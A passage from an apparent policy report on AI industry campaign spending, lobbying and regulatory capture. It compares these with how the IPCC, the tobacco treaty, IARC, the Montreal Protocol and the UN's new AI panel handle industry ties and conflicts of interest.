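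Scepticism about AI risk is still easy to find. Baum was thinking of sceptical computer scientists, whom a company could quote without paying them. They would be hard to dismiss because the people who understand AI best are often those who build it, which Baum compared to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco. Today some of the sharpest sceptics are critics of the industry. Writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that executives' warnings of catastrophe owe more to *Terminator* and *The Matrix* than to facts. A company could quote that against a safety law, although Kayser-Bril objects to weak regulation.

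The uncertainty has also lasted, as METR's doubts about the methods behind Anthropic's risk report showed. Climate projections rest on physics that anyone can demonstrate in a laboratory, as Baum pointed out, but there is no comparable theory of intelligence.

### Campaign money

Organised spending has now begun, and it far exceeds what the Global Climate Coalition spent. Most of it goes through super PACs, American committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. The two dominant networks are Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and supports a single federal law that would override stricter state laws. Public First started some months later to oppose Leading the Future. The table combines two pages from Citation Needed's project tracking political money, *Leading the Future* and *Public First*,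 with figures from Anthropic and election results from Gage (2026), *The AI Factions*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists ($50 million); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million to the parent non-profit); Anthropic staff ($3.2 million to the super PACs) |
| Election spending | $37.3 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
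| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $13.2 million for |
| General election | Lost all three competitive races it picked | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |

Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York's legislature, was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, so this contest accounted for more than 40% of that total.

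Gage, using figures from the news site Transformer up to 6 November, gives different totals of $27.9 million for the industry's side and $44.4 million for committees that want stricter rules. Late filings may explain part of the difference. On either count, the industry's side fell well short of the $125 million that Leading the Future had planned to spend, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Some of the money supporting regulation came from teachers' unions and Democratic donors rather than AI companies. Still, nothing in the climate record resembles a leading producer paying for a campaign to regulate its own product. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift, it stated that powerful AI systems can take harmful actions outside their users' control. Anthropic bars Public First from spending its $40 million on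 elections, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the super PACs.

The AI super PACs' advertisements also differ from those of the fossil-fuel groups. Most do not mention AI, according to the forum post *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, and instead discuss health care, the cost of living and corruption. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 video campaigns. One said a Democrat in Utah had "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". The petroleum group of 1998 wanted ordinary people to doubt the science, whereas these committees want to get particular people into Congress, which does not require changing what anyone thinks about AI. Their spending is strong evidence of an organised attempt to shape the rules, but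 almost no evidence of manufactured doubt. Build American AI, a non-profit affiliated with Leading the Future, is closer to the fossil-fuel groups' approach. It runs issue campaigns against stricter regulation, presents them as a grassroots movement, and does not have to name its donors.

How much any of this achieved is doubtful. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that day, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that swing. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, also call AI's influence on the congressional results unclear. In one poll, 56% of voters named AI and data centres as a crucial or major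 factor in their vote, but more named other issues, such as the cost of living.

Lobbying is harder to follow than campaign spending because most of it happens in private. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry employed 85% of them. That count is three years old and doesn't cover what the lobbyists said.

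### Three studies of influence

Researchers have tried to get at the message by reading news reports, interviewing insiders and analysing letters to regulators.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of "corporate capture", by which they mean that public bodies come to act for companies instead of for people. They found 249 instances of these patterns in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common included claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape, along with violations and contentious readings of competition, privacy, copyright and labour law.

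The study is a good catalogue of methods but a poor measure of how often companies use them, because journalists decided what to report and the articles come from weeks when regulation was the main topic. It also counts an executive's argument that a rule would stifle innovation, whether or not the argument is true. The researchers concede in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* that they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. For the comparison with climate, the most useful result is that they found economic arguments such as "regulation stifles innovation", which is not a claim about how dangerous AI is. The petroleum group of 1998 thought its side had been wrong to rely on such arguments.

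Wei and colleagues set a stricter test for capture, under which the policy has to go against the public interest and industry influence has to be the cause. In early 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. In 15 interviews, experts said that companies influence policy by setting the agenda. Direct advocacy came up in 13, academic research in 10 and managing the information that officials receive in nine.

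Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured. They worried mainly that the country would end up with rules that were too weak, or with none. This goes against the classic economic theory of capture, in which established companies welcome strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Wei and colleagues add that companies accuse each other of capture when it suits them. The interviewer showed each expert a list of possible methods, which must have prompted some of the answers, so the counts need some caution. The study also approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the people who do the influencing had no chance to describe how they do it.

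*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the three studies, tests the theory of information capture, in which companies win by overwhelming officials with more technical material than anyone else can supply or check. When a US agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone may send a written comment. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests about AI, and kept 2,664 after dropping attachments of under two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and some other files. A language model extracted the citations, and about four in five were correct in a hand-checked sample. The researchers then compared types of commenter while holding the length of the comment constant.

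| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses themselves, so companies may rely on their associations to make arguments backed by citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone are probably not a means of information capture.

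That is a fair reading for *cited* evidence. But a company can write "our tests found no problem" without citing anything, and officials who cannot see the tests may have to rely on that claim. Such a comment would score poorly on evidence in the study, even though it contains information that only the developer has. A well-documented comment also does not necessarily change a rule. Tran and colleagues mention earlier research by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules in general. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

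In the study's figures, 16% of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40% for universities. The study therefore goes too far in saying that businesses refer most often to their own research and suggesting that this may be a form of information capture. Businesses did stand out for citing preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review. Preprints made up 64% of businesses' references to their own research, compared with 39% for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 references.

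### Do companies understate the danger or overstate it?

None of the three studies compares what companies say about AI risk with an independent estimate of that risk, and observers of these companies disagree about whether they exaggerate or downplay it.

The first possibility, which Baum feared, is that companies play down risk to avoid rules. Leading the Future's programme, the innovation argument and Anthropic's reassuring letter to Congress about its models' break-ins all fit this. But someone can oppose a rule because they think it is costly or badly drafted and still believe the danger is real. The evidence that companies resist regulation is therefore much better than the evidence that they misstate the risk.

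Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies exaggerate the risk. In his account, politicians in early 2023 were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and the coming AI Act threatened the companies' profits. Executives including Elon Musk then called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a warning about extinction. By September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warning's words and praising the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. He argues that talk of distant catastrophe makes present harms look small and makes developers look like the only people able to control their systems.

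The sequence of events is real, but Kayser-Bril offers no document showing the motive, and he himself says a secret agreement is unlikely. The EU still adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its duties cover many present-day uses, so any diversion was incomplete. He also notes that the nuclear industry always played down its real catastrophes. That makes the AI companies' behaviour unusual, but it also suggests that advertising a product as a threat to civilisation is not an obvious way to escape regulation.

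Yew and Judge (2025), as summarised by Tran and colleagues, argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight more subtly, towards voluntary standards that favour the companies. This can happen without exaggeration if officials accept the companies' definition of the problem. Baum anticipated something similar, writing that AI companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment, or might cast doubt on the safety of their rivals' systems.

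Some leaders may believe what they say. Baum cited a survey, done before there was much revenue to protect, in which only two of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence dismissed the risks. Sincerity does not remove the problem, because a company can hire and promote people who believe both that AI is dangerous and that their employer is the right one to build it.

The three explanations predict different behaviour.

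| Observation | Companies understate the danger | Companies overstate it | Leaders believe what they say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimates in internal documents | Higher than in public | Lower than in public | About the same |
| A binding rule that slows every developer | Oppose it | Oppose it, but support rules for rivals or distant systems | Support it |
| Reassuring new evidence | Publicise it | Play it down | Lower their estimates, in private too |

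Internal documents would be the best test, as they were for Exxon, but Exxon's took decades to come out through courts and leaks. Stock-market filings may soon offer a quicker test. OpenAI and Anthropic are moving towards a listing, and listed companies must describe their main risks to investors and are legally liable if they mislead them. Researchers could compare those descriptions with what the same companies tell legislators and customers, as Supran and Oreskes compared Exxon's scientific papers with its advertisements. The comparison would have to allow for the fact that lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of.

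Kayser-Bril's point about the moratorium is weaker evidence than it seems, because a sincere signatory might refuse to stop alone, expecting rivals to carry on. A company's position on rules that bind everyone is better evidence, and the companies differ on such rules. OpenAI's president has paid for a campaign against stricter rules, while its chief executive signed the warning about extinction. Anthropic has paid for a campaign in favour of stricter rules, which is hard to reconcile with understating the danger but fits either of the other explanations. Critics cited by Citation Needed suspect that Anthropic supports policies that would help its business. Anthropic's own draft bill, which safety advocates found weaker than the main one before Congress, doesn't settle whether they are right. AI companies may differ too much for any of the three theories to describe them all.

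### Asking for more evidence

A company can also delay a rule without misstating any risk, by asking for better evidence first. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that this demand can delay regulation. Even an honest demand can have that effect. If a legislature waits for proof of harm, and developers hold most of the records that could supply it, the developers can prolong the wait simply by keeping those records private. Hiscott quotes S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco while the company was hiding evidence about smoking: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

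Casper and his co-authors cite "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst", a piece by Andreessen Horowitz, the venture-capital firm of Leading the Future's largest donors. Tran and colleagues see a contradiction between such appeals for evidence and the thin evidence in businesses' comments, and call the appeals a potential delay tactic. They did not check whether the companies that ask for evidence are the same ones that fail to supply it. People outside industry have made similar appeals. In the journal *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors, many of them academics, called for AI policy based on science and evidence.

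How much evidence to ask for depends on what the rule would cost. If a rule costs C and would remove a share e of the risk of a harm H, it is worth having when the probability of the harm is above

p = C / (e × H)

If an accident would cost $100 billion, a reporting rule that costs $0.1 billion and halves the risk pays for itself when the accident is more than 0.2% likely. A ban that costs $50 billion and removes the risk pays for itself only when the accident is more than 50% likely. Near-certainty is therefore far too much to demand before accepting the reporting rule, but much less unreasonable to demand before accepting the ban. Hiscott makes a similar distinction between rules on process, such as registering models and reporting on their risks, and rules on what companies may produce. In food law, nutrition labels are process rules, while ingredient bans restrict what companies may produce.

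The best reply to Casper and his co-authors starts from the same formula. If the possible harm is $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, the ban is worth its cost at a probability of only 0.5%. Nobody can tell 0.5% from 0.05% for a system that does not exist yet, so whoever guesses the probability decides the policy. A government that drops its standard of evidence because companies abuse it would have no defence against a campaigner, or a company with a slower product, who invents a large enough catastrophe. It would also lose the benefits of whatever it banned, and might never learn that the danger was small.

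This is a strong objection to costly bans based on weak evidence. It is much weaker against rules that require developers to record and report what their systems do, because those rules would produce some of the missing numbers. The rules would still have to specify what developers report and who checks it. If developers decide this themselves, the result may be the kind of voluntary standard that Yew and Judge warn about.

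## Comparison of institutions: how climate and health panels limit industry influence

When a law depends on what experts conclude, someone has to decide who sits on the expert panel and what ties to industry they may have. Governments have faced this decision with climate change, tobacco, cancer and the ozone layer, and have given industry a different role each time. The IPCC lets company scientists take part and relies on co-authors, reviewers and governments to limit their influence.

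### From nomination to final draft

The IPCC's member governments elect its scientific leaders, known as the Bureau, and approve the outline of each report. Governments and observer organisations, which include business and environmental groups, then nominate authors. The Bureau members in charge of each working group choose authors from these nominations and can add others. Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, each author team should include a range of scientific views, people from rich and poor countries, and both newcomers and veterans. Lead authors can enlist contributing authors to supply text, data or graphs, but remain responsible for the chapter.

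The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the panel's procedures in *Climate change assessments* (2010). It reported that the panel had no formal criteria for selecting authors, and that few of the people the Council consulted knew why some scientists were chosen and others were not. Scientists from developing countries complained that their governments sometimes put politics ahead of qualifications. The panel has since adopted criteria, and the Bureau has to report how far it met them, but governments still draw up most of the lists of nominees.

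Experts review the first draft, and governments join them for the second. The 2007 report on the impacts of climate change received 33,031 comments from experts and 4,047 from governments. Industry can comment too, as the Global Climate Coalition did. The IPCC (2022) list of reviewers for the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming includes an employee of the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company. The risk is limited because reviewers must object in writing and the panel later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. Some of the people the Council consulted were more worried that an organised campaign could overwhelm the authors with comments.

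Each chapter of an IPCC report has two to four review editors, who check that the authors take comments seriously and that the text reflects real controversies. They may not write or review the chapter they oversee. This protection failed in the 2007 report, which contained a false projection that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University wrote in her review that some large glaciers in the region seemed to be growing, and cited papers. The writing team noted that it could not get the papers and would consider them for the final version. The Indian government asked the team to add a reference or delete the projection, but it stayed in the chapter.

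No company was behind this careless error, which overstated the danger, but a review that missed it could also miss a deliberate one. The Council traced the problem to weak enforcement and called for review editors to use their authority more fully. It added that even then the review would not be truly independent, because the co-chairs who lead a report also select its review editors. At the US National Research Council, a separate committee of about 30 academy members oversees the review and reports to the governing board.

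### Approval by governments

Delegates then go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, while the authors sit on a podium and judge whether each proposed change fits the chapters. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes this process, based partly on observing the panel's sessions between 2014 and 2022. If a few delegations object to a sentence, they may settle it with the authors in a corridor. If many object, the chair sets up a formal side meeting led by two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The sentence is agreed once nobody else asks to speak.

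If the two sides cannot agree, the panel can record the dissent in a footnote or the minutes, or governments can agree to delete the sentence. De Pryck writes that the panel could hardly change a statement against the authors' wishes without drawing severe criticism, but that deletions do happen. Governments can therefore remove a true statement more easily than they can insert a false one. In 2014, several governments opposed a graph of emissions by countries' income group and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto treaty had worked, because both were relevant to negotiations then under way. The philosopher John Broome, an author that year, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice and became "suddenly more cooperative" when the authors threatened to resign.

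De Pryck judges that most government comments make the summary clearer, and Houghton thought the same of those made in Madrid. Approval also makes it awkward, though not impossible, for a government to dispute the findings later. After approving the 1.5°C summary in 2018, the United States had the minutes record that approval did not mean endorsement. The panel has also closed the gap that Santer's critics exploited. Once governments have accepted a chapter, its authors may make only minor edits and changes needed for consistency with the summary, and they must list the consistency changes in writing.

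Pressure has continued nonetheless. At the 2018 session, Saudi Arabia threatened to block the summary unless the panel changed a passage saying national pledges were inadequate, according to an AFP report quoted in The Energy Mix's *‘Blatant Political Capture’ Feared as Saudi Aramco Economist Nominated to Lead IPCC*. Saudi Arabia eventually backed down.

Many governments want the next IPCC reports finished before 2028, when countries will take stock of progress under the Paris climate agreement, while others want more time to review the drafts. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025) records that both sides said they were defending developing countries. More time would help a small ministry with few scientists, but it would also suit a government that wanted the reports to miss the deadline. In March 2026 Saudi Arabia warned that postponing the question could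 leave the panel without an approved budget, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*, but the session ended without a decision.

### The conflict-of-interest policy

Until 2011, IPCC authors did not have to declare outside interests. The InterAcademy Council found that the panel had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders, authors or support staff. Critics had questioned the outside work of Rajendra Pachauri, Robert Watson's successor as chair, who had advised energy companies. The Council did not investigate those claims because they were outside its mandate, but it recommended a rigorous policy. The panel adopted one in May 2011 and added procedures and a disclosure form that November (IPCC, 2016).

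| Role | Declares interests to the IPCC? | Who decides whether there is a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Chair and other Bureau members | Yes, before election and then yearly | The panel's conflict-of-interest committee |
| Lead authors and review editors | Yes, before starting and then yearly | The Bureau members of their working group |
| Staff who support a working group | Yes, before appointment, with later changes | The Bureau members of that working group |
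| Contributing authors | No | – |
| Expert reviewers | No | – |
| Government delegates | No | – |

The IPCC's disclosure form covers jobs and consulting, research funding, investments, patents, expert testimony, seats on boards (including those of campaign groups) and who pays for the person's IPCC travel. Answering "yes" does not disqualify anyone. Under the IPCC (2024) policy, a conflict exists only if a person could make a "direct and material gain" from a report's conclusions. The panel treats a strong opinion as bias rather than a conflict, and tries to balance it by mixing authors with different views. Someone with a conflict can sell the shares involved or stay out of the relevant discussions. If that doesn't resolve the conflict, the committee can still admit an author whose contribution is unique, but it has to publish the conflict and its reasons for admitting the author.

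The policy has three large gaps. It covers only current interests, so a scientist who left an oil company last year would normally have nothing to declare, whereas journals such as Nature and Science also ask about recent years. It does not cover the delegates who approve the summary, except to advise authors not to approve their own text on behalf of a government. The panel also keeps disclosure forms confidential. The Council had suggested this, perhaps because people disclose more in private, but it means outsiders cannot check the decisions.

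The panel also largely judges its own conflicts of interest. The conflict-of-interest committee consists of the members of the panel's executive committee and two legal experts from its parent UN bodies. The procedures once also provided for an expert advisory group, but IPCC (2016) contains a proposal to delete it, and the current procedures don't include one. In February 2026 the committee reviewed the forms of all 46 Bureau members and found no conflicts, according to IPCC (2026). That finding may well be right, since most Bureau members are academics or government scientists, but a committee that defined conflicts too narrowly would also have found none.

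### Oil-company scientists as authors

Haroon Kheshgi of ExxonMobil worked on the climate panel's 1995 and 2001 reports. In April 2017 the panel was still selecting authors from oil companies, choosing one from ExxonMobil and one from Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, for its 1.5°C report. The US government had proposed the ExxonMobil author, according to Global Policy Forum's *ExxonMobil and SaudiAramco to write intergovernmental report on impacts of global warming* (2017). ETC Group (2017), a campaign organisation, announced that 108 civil-society groups had asked the panel to reconsider. The groups argued that the choice broke the panel's policy and that companies which had paid for climate denial should not help to write the assessment.

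The argument returned in 2025 over Mustafa Babiker, a Sudanese economist who had worked for Saudi Aramco for almost two decades. Saudi Arabia nominated him, and that August the panel made him a coordinating lead author of its next report (Mathiesen, 2025, *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report*). He was due to share the post with two others, on a chapter about government policies for cutting emissions. Tzeporah Berman, who campaigns for a treaty against fossil fuels, called the nomination one of the most blatant examples of political capture by the oil industry she had seen. A Saudi spokesperson told Mathiesen that the country works to ensure the panel's output reflects "rigorous science".

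Babiker is a qualified academic who had already led a chapter of the previous report, and oil companies employ people who understand energy markets better than most professors do. A single author also has limited power, as Jakob Zscheischler and Andrew Dessler said in E&E News' *Climate critics try to discredit IPCC author for linking disasters* while defending a colleague whom critics accused of bias *against* the fossil-fuel industry. Kheshgi's case suggests a further benefit, since a company is easier to refute when it disputes a report its own scientist helped write.

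These arguments are more convincing for physical science than for policy. In the 2001 reports, peer-reviewed articles made up 84% of the references on physical science but only 36% of those on cutting emissions, where authors relied more on company and government reports. An author with an interest in the outcome has more freedom to choose among such sources, and co-authors have less to check those sources against. Carbon taxes and limits on drilling also affect Aramco's income far more directly than an estimate of past warming does.

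Under the procedures, Babiker could start work only if the Bureau members of his working group found no unresolvable conflict of interest, or if the committee made a public exception for him. The policy's wording could have allowed the Bureau members to find no such conflict, because an economist's salary does not depend directly on one chapter. But under the policy, anything that could make a reasonable person question an author's objectivity is also a *potential* conflict, and employment by the world's largest oil company surely qualifies. Publishing the reasoning in such cases would be a small burden on the panel.

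### Keeping the industry out, letting it watch, giving it a seat

Other bodies have chosen simpler rules.

| Body | Question it answers | Role of industry |
|---|---|---|
| WHO tobacco-control treaty | How should governments reduce smoking? | Kept out of policymaking |
| IARC, the WHO's cancer agency | Can this substance cause cancer? | May watch the meeting, but not draft or vote |
| Montreal Protocol technology panel | Which uses of ozone-damaging chemicals can be replaced, and how soon? | Its experts sit on the panel |

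The tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, came into force in 2005. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco-control policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under guidelines from 2008, officials should meet companies only when necessary to regulate them, hold those meetings openly, and refuse partnerships, gifts and industry drafts of laws. Governments had good reason to be this strict, because in 2000 an expert committee used the companies' own documents to show that the industry had worked for years to undermine the World Health Organization, partly through supposedly independent scientists.

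Excluding tobacco companies also sacrificed little expertise, because researchers could study smokers without the companies' help and policymakers did not need their advice on whether people should smoke. But the article applies only "in accordance with national law", the guidelines are not binding, and some governments own the industry. China is a party to the treaty, and its state company makes nearly half of the world's cigarettes. A rule against companies is of limited use when the government owns the company, and the IPCC has the same difficulty with Saudi Arabia.

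At the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), working groups of scientists without conflicting interests write the assessment and classify the substance. An expert with a conflict but essential knowledge can attend as an "invited specialist", who may answer questions but not draft text about the cancer data or take part in the classification. Companies and campaign groups can send scientifically qualified observers, who may speak only when the chair allows it. The agency publishes participants' names before the meeting and uses only publicly available evidence, which rules out companies' private studies.

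These rules apply to people on every side. A Monsanto observer attended the 2015 meeting on glyphosate, the weedkiller covered in the company's ghost-written review. Because the statistician Christopher Portier worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, he took part as an invited specialist without a vote. Soon after the meeting he became a paid consultant to lawyers suing Monsanto. His critics see this as proof that the panel was biased, but the rules had kept him from voting and could not cover an interest he acquired later.

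It is hard to say whether IARC's exclusions produce better verdicts. Most regulators disagreed with IARC about glyphosate, but they could have done so even if neither side had a biased member. IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators assess whether it does so at the doses people receive. Regulators also read the unpublished company studies that IARC leaves out.

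The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, spray cans and the cleaning of electronics. Its technology panel and committees have always included engineers from companies that made or used these chemicals. Countries have since phased out nearly all the controlled substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

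The CFC industry did not cooperate at first. In early March 1988, DuPont, the largest producer, told US senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after a major scientific review linked CFCs to ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

Several conditions made it safe to include industry on the panel. A separate panel of scientists judged the damage to the ozone layer, so the engineers had no say in whether the chemicals were harmful. The treaty had already set limits, so a company could profit from finding a substitute but could no longer count on stopping the controls by raising doubt. Companies also had conflicting interests. An electronics firm that had learned to clean circuit boards without CFCs had no reason to protect DuPont's sales, and could contradict a rival who called the change impossible. Finally, the panel's claims were easy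 to check by testing whether a new refrigerator worked.

The ozone panels did not at first rely on strict disclosure to limit industry influence. In 2010, the InterAcademy Council found that some panels had a code of conduct on avoiding conflicts of interest, but members did not have to fill in disclosure forms. The parties to the Montreal Protocol added disclosure rules for the technology panel in 2012.

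The results were weaker when fewer of these conditions held. Growers who used the pesticide methyl bromide had fewer good substitutes and little to gain from switching. Developed countries were due to stop using it in 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions for Californian strawberry fields until 2016. An AI panel on which developers judged whether their own systems were dangerous would lack the most important condition, a separate body that decides on harm.

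### The Climate Working Group of 2025

In 2025 the US government set up a climate panel with almost none of these protections. It wanted to repeal the "endangerment finding", the Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 decision that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Federal limits on vehicle emissions depend on that finding. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, a former chief executive of a fracking company, personally picked five well-known critics of mainstream climate assessments as authors: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. He did so shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the national climate assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

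Wright wrote in the foreword to the group's July report that he had not controlled its conclusions. That may be true, but he did not need to, because he chose authors whose views were already on record. The drug companies that Holman and Bruner describe used the same method. A conflict-of-interest form would have made little difference. Koonin had been chief scientist at BP, but he left in 2009, and the IPCC's policy does not cover ties that old. The group's main weaknesses were that its authors agreed with one another and did not have to answer comments from outside reviewers.

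Some of the five had a reasonable complaint that IPCC lead authors do not always cite views they disagree with. Christy told the InterAcademy Council this in 2010, and the Council recommended that lead authors document the range of views they had considered. That remedy adds dissenters to a wider group, whereas Wright's panel consisted only of dissenters.

The scientific reviews came after publication. In September 2025, more than 85 climate scientists, organised by Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a response of over 400 pages accusing the group of selecting evidence and misrepresenting studies. The same month, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger.

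The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists had sued in August under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires groups advising the government to be fairly balanced, meet in public and open their records. The group had met at least 18 times in secret, according to SEJ's *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*. The government replied that the law did not apply because the five had merely exchanged facts with an official. On 17 September, Judge William Young rejected this argument and found that the report was policy advice, not merely a literature review. But he refused to order the immediate release of the records, which the plaintiffs wanted for their comments on the planned repeal (Climate Litigation Database, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, 2025).

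By December the government had stopped contesting the claim that it had broken the law. In a brief, the plaintiffs called this conceding liability (Environmental Defense Fund, 2026), but the government's lawyer told the judge that there were "really no concessions" he would like to present (E&E News, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). The judge ordered the department to hand over the group's records and, in January, the names of federal employees who had commented on its draft.

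On 30 January 2026 he ruled that the group had been subject to the law all along. He concluded that the violations were "established as a matter of law", as Lisa Friedman reported in the New York Times. But he also declared that the release of the records had remedied the harm to the plaintiffs, and he dismissed the claims against the Environmental Protection Agency for lack of persuasive evidence. The plaintiffs had also asked him to set aside the department's unlawful actions, but the judgment contains no order withdrawing the report. The report was still the latest entry in the database in October 2026.

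The department had disbanded the group long before the judgment, and in February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed the endangerment finding anyway, relying mainly on its reading of the Clean Air Act. The public learned how the panel had worked through the law on advisory committees, but only about six months after the agency had cited the panel's report in the proposal. Critics had more success challenging the science. They answered the report within weeks because they needed only the published text, which they could not have done if the evidence had been private.

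### How well the rules work

Nobody has run the same assessment both with and without a safeguard, so the evidence consists of cases. The IPCC cases suggest that pressure comes mainly through government delegations. Saudi Arabia's objections in 1995 and 2018, the fights over the 2014 summary and the dispute over the timetable all came from delegates, whom the conflict-of-interest policy does not cover. There is no comparable record of an oil-company author distorting a chapter. However, pressure is easier to observe in a public session than inside a writing team, so this difference may partly reflect where people have looked.

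Government approval has mostly made the summaries vaguer or more cautious. De Pryck describes how delegates add caveats, remove references to particular countries and sectors, and lead some authors to censor themselves before the session begins. This is a drawback for a body that reports a danger, but the same habit would help a body that had to certify a product as safe, because a few doubtful governments could keep out an overconfident sentence. They could also block a sound one. Critics have suggested giving the chapters more prominence than the summary, or moving the most political questions to a separate body outside governments' control.

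Strict exclusion can also deprive a panel of expertise, depending on who holds the knowledge. The loss was small for tobacco and would have been large for refrigeration. IARC lets experts with conflicts of interest speak but not vote, which keeps most of the benefit of exclusion as long as the voting members know enough to notice when an expert is misleading them. This works less well when nearly everyone competent has industry ties, as in the social media research that Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied, because the agency must then choose between a panel with conflicts and one without experts.

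Researchers could test the IPCC's rules by comparing successive drafts of chapters with and without industry authors, checking whether the wording moved in the industry's favour and which comments prompted the change. No one seems to have tested the rules this directly. The drafts and comments are public, but the panel does not publish authors' declared interests and destroys the forms five years after each round of reports ends, so researchers would have to reconstruct those ties from other records.

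## Existing and proposed safeguards for judging whether AI is safe

No public body has the job of declaring an advanced AI system safe, but several bodies assess the evidence. A legislature that made a ban depend on expert consensus would probably turn to one of them. All were created in 2023 or later, and most have less developed rules on independence than the IPCC.

### The UN's scientific panel

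In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They summarise existing research for governments but do not recommend policies or cover military AI.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN's AI safety panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the applications, according to Secretary-General António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then proposed 40 names. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 despite strong opposition from the United States, according to Desmarais's *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*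 (2025), no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

Company employees can serve on the UN's AI panel. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* place them at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Another member is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, and at least six others have founded or run a technology business. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic. The biographies do not cover research grants or shareholdings, so the number of ties to companies is probably higher.

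The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had recommended choosing experts with no direct ties to industry or government. This rule would have excluded these five employees and possibly some members who advise governments. The panel would have gained independence but lost people who know how companies build and test their systems.

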